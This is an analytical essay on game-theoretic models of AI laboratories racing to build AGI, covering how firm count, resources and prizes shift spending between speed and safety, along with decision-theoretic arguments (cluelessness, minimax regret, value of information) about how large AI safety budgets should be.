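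Suppose two equally capable teams both choose 90 percent safety, so each has a 45 percent chance of winning safely. If one team drops to 80 percent safety, it is certain to finish first, and its chance of winning safely rises to 80 percent. The other team then has the same reason to reduce its safety even further, so both can end up with a worse chance of winning safely than they started with.

This downward spiral depends partly on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* relaxes some of the assumptions behind such results and finds that the outcome depends on how much value a player thinks would be lost if the other won. A firm that would be fairly content with a rival's safe success has little reason to cut its own safety work.

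Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about their own and each other's progress. A commenter under *AI arms race* doubts that knowing more about their own progress has this effect, because leaders who discover that their work has become dangerous may spend much more on safety.

### More firms and more resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely once somebody builds AGI. They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

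A simple illustration, which is separate from their paper, produces the same pattern. Each firm's chance of finishing first is proportional to its spending on speed. If it wins, the probability of catastrophe equals the share of its resources that it spent on speed. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 50. When AGI is close enough for discounting not to matter, each of n firms does best by choosing

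speed share = (n − 1) / (2.5n − 1)

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed | Expected value of AGI to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | +25 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 |
| 8 | 37% | −10.5 |

With two firms, each has a 37.5 percent chance of a safe win, which adds 37.5 to its expected payoff, and a 25 percent chance of losing 50, which subtracts 12.5. Adding firms lowers each firm's chance of winning and makes a catastrophe more likely, and the critical number of firms is four.

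With eight firms, no firm gains by leaving. A firm that quits gives up its chance of the prize but still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so its expected loss rises from 10.5 to about 18. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

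In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses when the number of firms passes the critical number. In the illustration, firms with very few resources spend a third of them on speed, regardless of how many rivals they have. As resources grow, that share falls towards 25 percent with two firms and rises towards 37 percent with eight.

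When two firms compete, both want AGI soon. Once they have enough resources to reach it quickly, extra speed matters less to them and they can spend more on safety. When eight firms compete, each would prefer AGI to arrive late, so each spends less on speed. But if AGI is close whatever any one firm does, holding back achieves little. Cheaper chips for every laboratory could therefore lower the risk in a market with few firms and raise it in a crowded one. Nobody has measured the prize or the firms' losses well enough to tell which case describes the present market.

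Bueno de Mesquita thinks these incentives help explain why firms ask for regulation while investing billions in development, since a rule that applied to all of them would ease the pressure to keep up. OpenAI may be an example. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported its appeal for a slowdown in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, less than a week after the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

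### The size of each incentive

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates how much each incentive contributes in the 18-month scenario described earlier. Three laboratories each keep 5 percent of their computing power in safety research and choose how much to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. The prize is commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

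The hurdle is how much another month of delay must lower the total hazard (the monthly hazards added together) before a laboratory will accept it:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

| Part of the hurdle | Size, percent a month |
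|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Harm to the other laboratories | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 |

If the three laboratories chose one speed together, only the first part would remain, because no laboratory could get ahead and the group would bear all the harm it caused. A racing laboratory's hurdle is 33 times as high. The next table shows what happens without each incentive. The 37 months in the second row come from an additional calculation using Gan's formula.

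| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the harm from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A head start doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The two incentives reinforce each other. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between the racing risk and the common-speed risk if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if the other incentive is removed before it. If the racing risk is 25 percent instead of 75, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent. The contest explains an average of 65 percent of the gap across the two orders when the racing risk is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent, so it isn't always the larger cause.

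Gan also infers the 7.5 rather than measuring how much executives want to win. He assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, calculates the hurdle that would lead them to do so, and attributes to the contest whatever the other two parts can't explain. If laboratories race for another reason, such as overconfidence about safety, he has overstated the contest's effect.

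Even the 69 months that are best for the laboratories may not be best for society. The calculation leaves out everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, which would justify more caution, and the public benefits of faster development, which would justify less delay.

The race also makes minimum safety shares less effective. According to a rough calculation with Gan's formulas, if every laboratory had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety and capability research stayed at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But moving fast would then be less dangerous, so each laboratory would raise capability research to 75 percent. This would cancel about a quarter of the benefit, and the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent.

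### When firms slow down without a regulator

Competing firms sometimes slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop capabilities at any time. Safety advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing at the same rate as safety.

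Suppose the hazard is constant above the safe level. If one firm races while the other's path stays the same, its profits grow 50 percentage points a year faster than if it paced. If both race, their profits grow only 10 points faster, because each firm's progress hurts the other's business. The two growth figures set the cutoffs:

| Hazard above the safe level | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Both firms race |
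| 10% to 50% a year | They race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 50% a year | Pacing can last, but racing forever can't |

In the middle range, both firms usually do better if both pace, but neither can get this benefit alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the rival keeps racing while the leader slows down until the rival catches up. The leader then earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to make it race. Even under the pacing strategy, the leader keeps racing if safety has already fallen too far behind.

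The firms tolerate so much danger because a disaster would cost them only their profits. In Jones's model, 10 percentage points of extra growth justify an extinction risk of up to about 1.7 percent a year at current US incomes. If profits and consumption grew equally fast, the two firms would keep racing at up to six times that risk.

Faster safety research makes pacing more likely in this model. If the speed of safety research rises from half to three quarters of the firms' top speed, both cutoffs halve, because firms give up less growth by staying safe. In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes laboratories race faster. That model has no risk-free speed, and slowing down removes less risk when safety research is better. A larger safety budget is therefore more likely to encourage restraint if firms can agree on what counts as safe at each stage.

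Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models, because a firm that races in secret builds up a lead before its rival can respond. Embedded evaluators who report on internal progress would let the rival respond sooner. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, because teams choose their safety levels only once and cannot respond later if a rival cheats.

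### If a less careful rival takes the lead

Firms often defend their speed by arguing that if they slowed down, somebody less careful would win. For society, the argument depends on four quantities. Let w be the firm's chance of winning, p the probability of catastrophe if it wins, and q the probability if its rival wins. Moving resources to safety lowers p by a, but it also lowers w by d. The move reduces the overall risk if

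w × a > d × (q − p + a)

The earlier estimate was that doubling safety research to 12 units, by taking 6 from capability research, would delay a laboratory by about 11 days. With Gan's figure for the value of a head start, that delay would lower a 50 percent chance of winning to 49.3 percent. The table assumes that p is 10 percent.

| Risk if the rival wins | Fall in the firm's own risk needed | Elasticity needed |
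|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any | Above 0 |
| 20% | 0.14 points | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.55 points | 0.08 |

At an elasticity of 0.1, the larger safety budget lowers the overall risk in all three cases, but at 0.01 it does so only if the rival is equally careful. The case for a smaller safety budget is also stronger if small leads are decisive. If a head start mattered ten times as much as Gan assumes, a firm with a rival at 20 percent would need an elasticity of at least 0.24 for the larger budget to lower the overall risk.

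The formula also assumes that only the winner's system is dangerous, whereas in Gan's model every laboratory's research adds to the danger. If one of the three laboratories nearly stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is much smaller than a common rule would achieve, but it contradicts the claim that one laboratory's restraint is useless.

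*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that the advantages of racing may be overestimated. Laboratories may also misjudge how careful their rivals are. If two laboratories each believe the other is twice as dangerous, at least one is wrong, but both will use that belief to defend racing.

The defence can justify a single firm's refusal to stop capability research while others continue. It is a weak reason to refuse a moderate increase in safety research, particularly if the chips would otherwise be used to serve customers, though the lost revenue could slow the firm down later.

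An agreement that slows every firm equally doesn't change which firms are ahead, so the defence doesn't count against it. Each firm would still gain by cheating, so the agreement needs a way to detect cheating. A regulator can bind every firm in its own country, so the main remaining objection is competition from foreign firms.

Leopold Aschenbrenner used the foreign version of the defence in 2024, when he called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", as quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. But if a race is likely enough to end in catastrophe, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a country does better by slowing down when it expects the other to slow down too.

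The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leading country may pause while the follower speeds up to overtake it. Convincing the follower that a catastrophe would be damaging ends this situation, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't. A regulator worried about China would therefore have to know how far ahead its own country is and how China judges the danger before concluding that a slower pace at home would raise the risk.

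### Remedies in the models

The models differ on how rivals respond when one firm commits to slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times the rest of what each expects to gain, and speed up if it is less. A firm could reduce the risk that rivals speed up by making its commitment conditional on similar commitments from them.

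Consolidation works more consistently. With two laboratories instead of three, Gan's hurdle falls from 8.3 to 5 percent a month, capability research from 50 to 11 percent, and the risk from 75 to 53 percent. He assumes that each laboratory keeps its own stock of chips, whereas a real merger would combine them. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving the remaining ones more resources. A merger could also raise prices for customers, which these calculations leave out.

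A government could instead subsidise one developer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy lets the favoured firm win the race while spending heavily on safety. The government would have to choose a careful firm and make sure the firm didn't spend the money on going faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can also help, because private firms may respond by becoming more careful.

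Other remedies reduce the reward for winning. In the example of two teams at 90 percent safety, a team no longer gains by dropping to 80 percent if the winner has to give the loser at least 44 percent of the prize. A team would still gain from smaller cuts in safety unless the shares were almost equal.

Publishing all capability research immediately would remove both the contest between laboratories and the harm they ignore in Gan's model. All laboratories would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead by speeding up. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and publication also gives the findings to foreign competitors and criminals.

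*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability can help prevent extinction, even though nobody would be left to sue, because smaller disasters and extinction can result from the same failure to align a system. A firm that takes precautions to avoid paying for the smaller disasters also makes extinction less likely.

A shared limit on speed would address the race between labs directly, but firms that negotiated one among themselves could break competition law, so Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on research speed and safety standards from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless.

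## What can be concluded without a model of research productivity

A sceptic can reject both the case for a much larger safety budget and the case for the present split. Both depend on how much another unit of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe, and nobody has measured that. If people can choose the number themselves, they can justify almost any budget. Philosophers developed the best arguments for this third position in debates about whether donors should try to prevent human extinction, so the arguments need some adapting to apply to a laboratory.

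### Corrections to the stakes

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that well-known calculations overstate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude. One of his examples is a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme against biological threats. They assume the programme cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent, and that without a catastrophe Earth would have a population of 10 billion for a million years. In their most favourable case, saving a year of life costs about 13 cents.

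Thorstad then adds the other dangers humanity faces. If the total risk of extinction is 20 percent a century, something else will probably destroy most of the future the programme protects, and the price rises to $50. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the price is $250. The best health charities save a year of life for roughly $100.

In Thorstad's model, if the risk stays constant from century to century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of one century of human life, whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent. A higher risk makes the reduction larger but shortens the expected future by the same factor. Getting a much larger value requires assuming that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which he calls the time of perils.

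These corrections hardly affect Jones's baseline or the main argument of Shulman and Thornley, because both count only people alive today. The corrections also don't show how much risk a given amount of spending removes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would remove 1 percent of the biological risk, and Thorstad kept that assumption. If the money removed only 0.1 percent, his estimate of $250 would rise to $2,500.

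Thorstad also concludes that because earlier calculations missed at least three important factors, present ones have probably missed others. A comment under *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, applies the same point to him, complaining that academic critics don't adequately consider model uncertainty either. Even if his constant-risk model is very probably right, the small chance that it is wrong could account for most of the expected value.

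### Invented and tiny probabilities

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad objects to relying on such small chances without evidence. A defender of the time of perils claim may say that it has at least a 1 percent chance of being true, which is enough when the stakes are so high. Thorstad calls such figures "manufactured probabilities". The strongest versions of the claim require the risk to fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries and then stay low for a million years or more. Countless other stories about the future compete with this one, and they can't all be true, so most must have very low probabilities.

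He adds that people on any side can invent further possibilities, and gives the deliberately silly example of a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. In a debate about budgets, an advocate could claim without evidence that safety research has at least a 1 percent chance of being extremely productive, and an opponent could claim, also without evidence, that it has at least a 1 percent chance of making a catastrophe happen sooner.

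The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whose work the post criticises, replied in the comments that his 1 percent was only an illustration. He argued that people start from different views about what is plausible, that Thorstad can't treat his own as the default, and that refusing to give a number in effect gives the possibility zero weight. This last point limits what the sceptic can conclude about budgets, because a laboratory that keeps safety at 6 of 100 units is acting on the belief that a seventh isn't worth funding, and there is no better evidence for that belief than for the opposite one.

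*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar criticism of forecasts of human extinction from AI. But even a perfect forecast of a 10 percent risk would not determine how to split the budget, because safety research might remove half of that risk or none of it.

Other critics doubt expected-loss reasoning when it multiplies a vast loss by a tiny probability, and would ignore probabilities below some threshold. Reflective Altruism cites thresholds of about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from Borel, and 1 in 2 quadrillion from Bradley Monton. The post also quotes a reply by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. People already act on smaller probabilities when they wear seat belts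 to reduce a risk of about 1 in a million on a 500-mile drive.

If the chance is proportional to the money, a donor who gives $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Condorcet and Borel would ignore that chance, but Monton would not. The objection to relying on such small chances is much weaker against a government or a laboratory that controls billions of dollars. It becomes stronger if the argument requires several unlikely claims about the distant future. Three independent claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, would reduce a chance of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 billion.

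### Cluelessness

More fundamentally, we may be unable to tell which option has the better consequences overall. Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, nothing suggests that the hidden effects favour one option, so it's reasonable to ignore them. In a complex case, there are systematic reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Safety research seems to be a complex case, because it may fix dangerous failures but may also speed up capability progress or make people too confident.

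One response is to estimate the total effect anyway and pick the option with the best expected result. According to Lewis (2023) in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" and grants that it may be correct in the end, while Andreas Mogensen suggests that it is naive. Both explore using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Should you go with your best guess* also argues that such indeterminate beliefs can be rational.

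A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose that shifting resources to safety adds 10 units of loss, but prevents 60 if safety research is productive and none if it isn't. The shift lowers expected loss if the probability that safety research is productive is above one sixth, or about 16.7 percent. Someone who puts that probability between 20 and 40 percent should therefore make the shift, but a range of 5 to 40 percent gives no clear answer, because the shift raises expected loss at 5 percent and lowers it at 40.

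In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers applying the maximality rule to such cases. The rule permits any option unless some alternative is better under every probability in the range. He concludes that if we take such deep uncertainty seriously and adopt a long-term perspective, no compelling decision theory supports the usual priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources.

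*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that the rule's verdict can depend on an arbitrary boundary. In the example, raising the range's lower bound from 16 to 17 percent makes the shift compulsory instead of optional, although nobody could defend such a precise boundary. The rule also does little to support the present split. With a range from 5 to 40 percent, it permits both keeping the split and making the shift, so a laboratory would need some other reason to prefer one.

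### Four arguments that leave out the missing number

The sceptic's position counts against four popular arguments for moving resources to safety.

Capability spending far exceeds safety spending, which suggests that safety gets too little. Impatient_Longtermist's multiples of 3,000 to 15,000, for instance, correspond to US budgets of about 1 to 8 percent of GDP and leave out the one-third of Jones's simulations in which the best budget was zero.

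A ratio can show what someone has to believe in order to defend it. Let B be the total benefit of capability research, and c the percentage by which that benefit rises when capability spending rises by 1 percent. If capability research brings no danger of its own, the best split satisfies

capability spending / safety spending = (c × B) / (e × p × D)

where e is the risk elasticity, p the probability of catastrophe and D the loss. A split of 94 to 6 is therefore right if c × B is about 16 times e × p × D. Critics of the split have to explain why that is wrong, which requires a value for e.

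Another argument appeals to the size of the stakes. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to Thorstad's paper, cites an estimate that the future could hold 10^52 people. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Thorstad's post quotes, gives this estimate a 0.01 percent chance of being right. He calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then add 10^28 lives in expectation. But if the same project raised the risk by the same amount, the expected loss would be 10^28 lives.

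Large stakes multiply the benefit of a safety project and the harm from its spillovers by the same factor, so they don't determine whether the project does more good than harm. Given good evidence that a project lowers the risk, large stakes justify spending a lot on it.

Thorstad's paper also shows how a large number can hide a demanding assumption. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, based on a future of a billion years. The cut sounds tiny. But humanity can't have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long unless the risk stays below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now. (Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.)

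The argument from neglect is better, because the best projects in a neglected field may still be available. If returns are logarithmic and two problems are equally important and equally likely to be solvable, the next unit of effort achieves a hundred times as much in a field that has received a hundredth as much effort as the other. But a field may also be neglected because its problem can't be solved, as with perpetual motion.

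It therefore matters why people neglect a field. Investors may stay away from safety research because it seems hopeless, or because they would receive only a small part of the benefit if it succeeded. The models of competing laboratories support the second explanation, since in them each firm ignores most of the harm that a catastrophe would cause. If that explanation is right, neglect is poor evidence that safety research is hopeless, but someone still has to show that the research works.

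Advocates also compare AI with other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and argue that AI developers should spend a similar share on safety. An airline can compare accident rates before and after it changes a procedure, so it has evidence about what its safety spending achieves. Airlines and power stations also spend on inspections, spare parts and backup systems, which differ greatly from research on an unsolved problem. If two industries face the same expected loss but safety spending has ten times the elasticity in one of them, that industry's best safety budget is ten times as large, other things being equal. The comparison supports testing AI systems before release better than it supports any particular research budget.

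### Break-even values and bounds

An analyst who is missing a number can calculate what it would have to be for one option to be better, then judge whether that value is believable. Thorstad discusses Christian Tarsney's example, in which $1 million can either buy 10,000 years of healthy life now or slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and then settles other stars. Under an assumed effect on survival, preventing extinction is the better choice if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34 percent a century.

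Thorstad then supposes that colonists need a thousand years to develop each planet before moving to the next, which lowers the break-even risk to about 0.145 percent a century. A break-even value therefore depends on the model's other assumptions, and in this example Tarsney still has to assume how much the money improves the chance of survival.

For AI budgets, it is more useful to calculate how much the spending must reduce the probability of catastrophe to break even. On Shulman and Thornley's values, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it lowers that probability by at least about 0.0015 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill's minimum estimate for $1 billion, scaled up in proportion, gives a reduction of 0.01 percentage points for $10 billion, almost seven times the break-even. The spending would still be worthwhile if that estimate were five times too high, but not if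 it were ten times too high.

Bounds can help when people can't agree on one value but accept a range. In the earlier illustration, safety has 6 of 100 units and a unit of capability research is worth 1. Suppose everyone agrees that the elasticity is between 0.01 and 0.1 and the probability of catastrophe is between 1 and 10 percent. Moving another unit to safety is then right for anyone who puts the loss from a catastrophe above 60,000 and wrong for anyone who puts it below 600. For a loss of 2,000, these ranges are too wide to determine whether the move is right.

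The result changes if each unit of capability research raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. The disputed range of losses is then only about 460 to 1,900, so someone who puts the loss at 2,000 should move the unit for any elasticity and probability within their ranges. This conclusion requires very little information about the productivity of safety research. However, it relies on an estimate of the danger from capability research, which nobody has measured either, and it mostly supports doing less capability research rather than more safety research.

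### Minimax regret

If people can't even agree on a useful range, they can use minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option would have done, given how things turn out. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote about it in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski later applied it to policy choices based on limited data.

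The table shows the earlier shift, which causes a loss of 10 and prevents a loss of 60 if safety research is productive. In the last row, the shift also causes 70 of harm, for example by speeding up dangerous capabilities.

| Safety research is | Net result of shifting | Regret if the laboratory shifts | Regret if it keeps the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | +50 | 0 | 50 |
| Unproductive | −10 | 10 | 0 |
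| Harmful | −80 | 80 | 0 |

If safety research can only be productive or unproductive, the worst regret is 10 for shifting budget to safety and 50 for keeping the current split, so the minimax-regret rule favours the shift. If safety research can also be harmful, the worst regret from shifting rises to 80, and the rule favours keeping the split. The result changes once the possible harm exceeds 40.

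The probability of harm does not affect this verdict. If harm has a 1 percent chance and productive research a 50 percent chance, the shift gains about 19 in expectation, yet minimax regret still rejects it. Adding a more extreme possibility can also reverse the verdict, as in Thorstad's carols example. If the shift might save 100, keeping the split has a worst regret of 90, and the rule favours the shift again. Minimax regret is useful only when people have good reasons for the possibilities they include.

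The rule gives a less erratic answer when the laboratory can make part of the shift. If all the costs and effects are proportional to the amount moved, the best choice without the harmful possibility is to move five sixths of the resources, with a worst regret of about 8. Including that possibility lowers the best share to about 38 percent and raises the worst regret to about 31.

### Gan's 13 safety technologies

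Gan applies minimax regret to his model of a single laboratory. A regulator must fix the shares of computing power for capability research, safety research and customers before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which he calls technologies: his baseline, nine that each change one feature, and three that combine several changes.

In some of the research technologies, safety research is a quarter, half, or one and a half times as productive as in the baseline. In others, knowledge from early models loses some of its value for stronger ones, or danger continues after the laboratory has finished the frontier. Others include spillovers, so that a unit of safety computing advances capability by the same amount as a fifth of a unit of capability research.

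Gan compares 11,804 combinations of shares. The chosen combination must stay within the limits on lost customer services and delay under all 13 technologies. He measures regret as the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the combination a regulator would choose if they knew the technology.

The next table covers the part of the test in which customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of their services (the main budget, as in the earlier comparison) and can use all the freed chips at the end (full redeployment). The fixed rule gives 50 percent of computing power to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers.

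| Safety technology | Risk at full speed | Risk under the fixed rule | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Full danger continues after the end | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |
| Spillover into capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Spillover, and safety learning grows with the stock of chips | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

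In the ten technologies without spillovers, the rule chosen in advance has a regret of at most 0.28 percentage points relative to the informed choice, at every budget Gan tests and whatever happens to the freed chips. With spillovers, its regret reaches 5.9 points in the case shown and is higher at some larger budgets. When he varies other assumptions of the model, the regret is at most 1.13 points without spillovers and ranges from 7.2 to 10.7 points with them.

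The regulator loses those 5.9 points by giving safety too little. When safety work also advances capability, a given rule causes less delay and customers lose fewer services, so a regulator who knew this could give safety more within the same limits. Gan's result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a large enough spillover can make new money for safety harmful, because his regulator can give capability research less computing power at the same time and his spillover is fairly small.

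He acknowledges the test's limits. It covers only fixed shares on a grid, so a rule off the grid might beat the informed choice by more than 0.28 points. The underlying hazard is the same in all 13 technologies. Safety research is always at least a quarter as productive as in the baseline, so the test leaves out the possibility that it achieves nothing. Regret can also be small when risk is high, as the 99.25 percent in the table shows, and regrets look smaller when every option leaves a catastrophe almost certain.

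The test also takes the sacrifice by customers as given. The regulator uses the whole allowance to lower the risk, without considering whether the reduction is worth the sacrifice. In the baseline, that sacrifice lowers the probability of catastrophe by 17 percentage points. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the same sacrifice lowers it by only 1.2 percentage points. So even if productivity hardly affects the best way to use a fixed sacrifice, it can affect whether the sacrifice is worth making.

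### The value of finding out

If the missing number matters this much, it may be worth paying to learn it. Lewis describes complex cluelessness as credal fragility, meaning that further evidence could easily change a person's best guess. Evidence is valuable to a laboratory when it could change what the laboratory does.

The shift in the earlier example costs 10, and saves 60 if safety research is productive. If the chance of this is one quarter, shifting without further information gains 5 in expectation. A laboratory that could first find out whether safety research was productive would shift only if it was, and would gain 12.5 in expectation. Perfect information is therefore worth 7.5.

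A real trial would sometimes give the wrong answer. If it is right 80 percent of the time, acting on its result gains 8.5 in expectation, which is 3.5 more than deciding without it, so the trial is worth running if it costs less than 3.5. Perfect information is worth the most, about 8.3, to someone who thinks the chance that safety research is productive is one sixth. It is worth less to people whose estimates are far from one sixth in either direction.

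A trial can also be worthwhile if it detects only harm. Suppose that safety research has a 25 percent chance of being productive, a 65 percent chance of being unproductive and a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Shifting loses 2 in expectation, so the laboratory should keep its split. If a trial could reveal in advance whether the research would be harmful, the laboratory could shift only when it would not be, and gain 6 in expectation.

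Gan's test gives some support to looking for spillovers first. At the main budget under full redeployment, knowing whether spillovers exist would reduce the regulator's worst regret from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is weak would leave it at 5.9. This assumes the information is free and perfect, and Gan warns that the result doesn't settle the value of measuring productivity in general. A laboratory deciding the size of its safety budget would still need to measure both spillovers and the productivity of safety research.

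### Small shifts, trials and published accounts

A laboratory can make a small change before it has this evidence. It could move 2 of its 100 units of computing power from capability to safety research for six months. Safety teams would have a third more computing power, and capability progress would be delayed by about two days if it grows with the square root of the computing power used for it. If the extra safety work achieved little, the laboratory could return the chips to capability research at the end.

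A laboratory can move chips back to capability research next quarter. Moving staff is harder to reverse, because people need time to learn a new field and may not want to go back. Keeping the present split also has irreversible effects, since a laboratory can't undo a discovery or recall a model whose weights it has released. If a dangerous capability might arrive before a trial ends, waiting for the result is also risky.

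The laboratory can plan each budget shift so that it also measures returns, for example by choosing at random which safety teams receive the extra chips. It only needs to find out whether the elasticity is above the break-even value. It should decide in advance which results would lead it to extend or reverse the shift. The trial can't measure how much the faults that the teams find contribute to the risk of catastrophe, so the laboratory would also have to state its own estimate.

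Outsiders need accounts to check any of this. Gan lists four things to measure: the computing power used for research, the computing power that customers use or leave idle, capability progress, and the rate at which particular safety work reduces the assessed hazard. He notes that laboratories don't yet keep accounts that an auditor could use for this purpose.

A laboratory could also publish the assumptions behind its split. For example, if it put the risk at 10 percent and the loss at 2,000, keeping safety at 6 units would imply an elasticity of about 0.03. Other researchers could compare that figure with the results of the trials.
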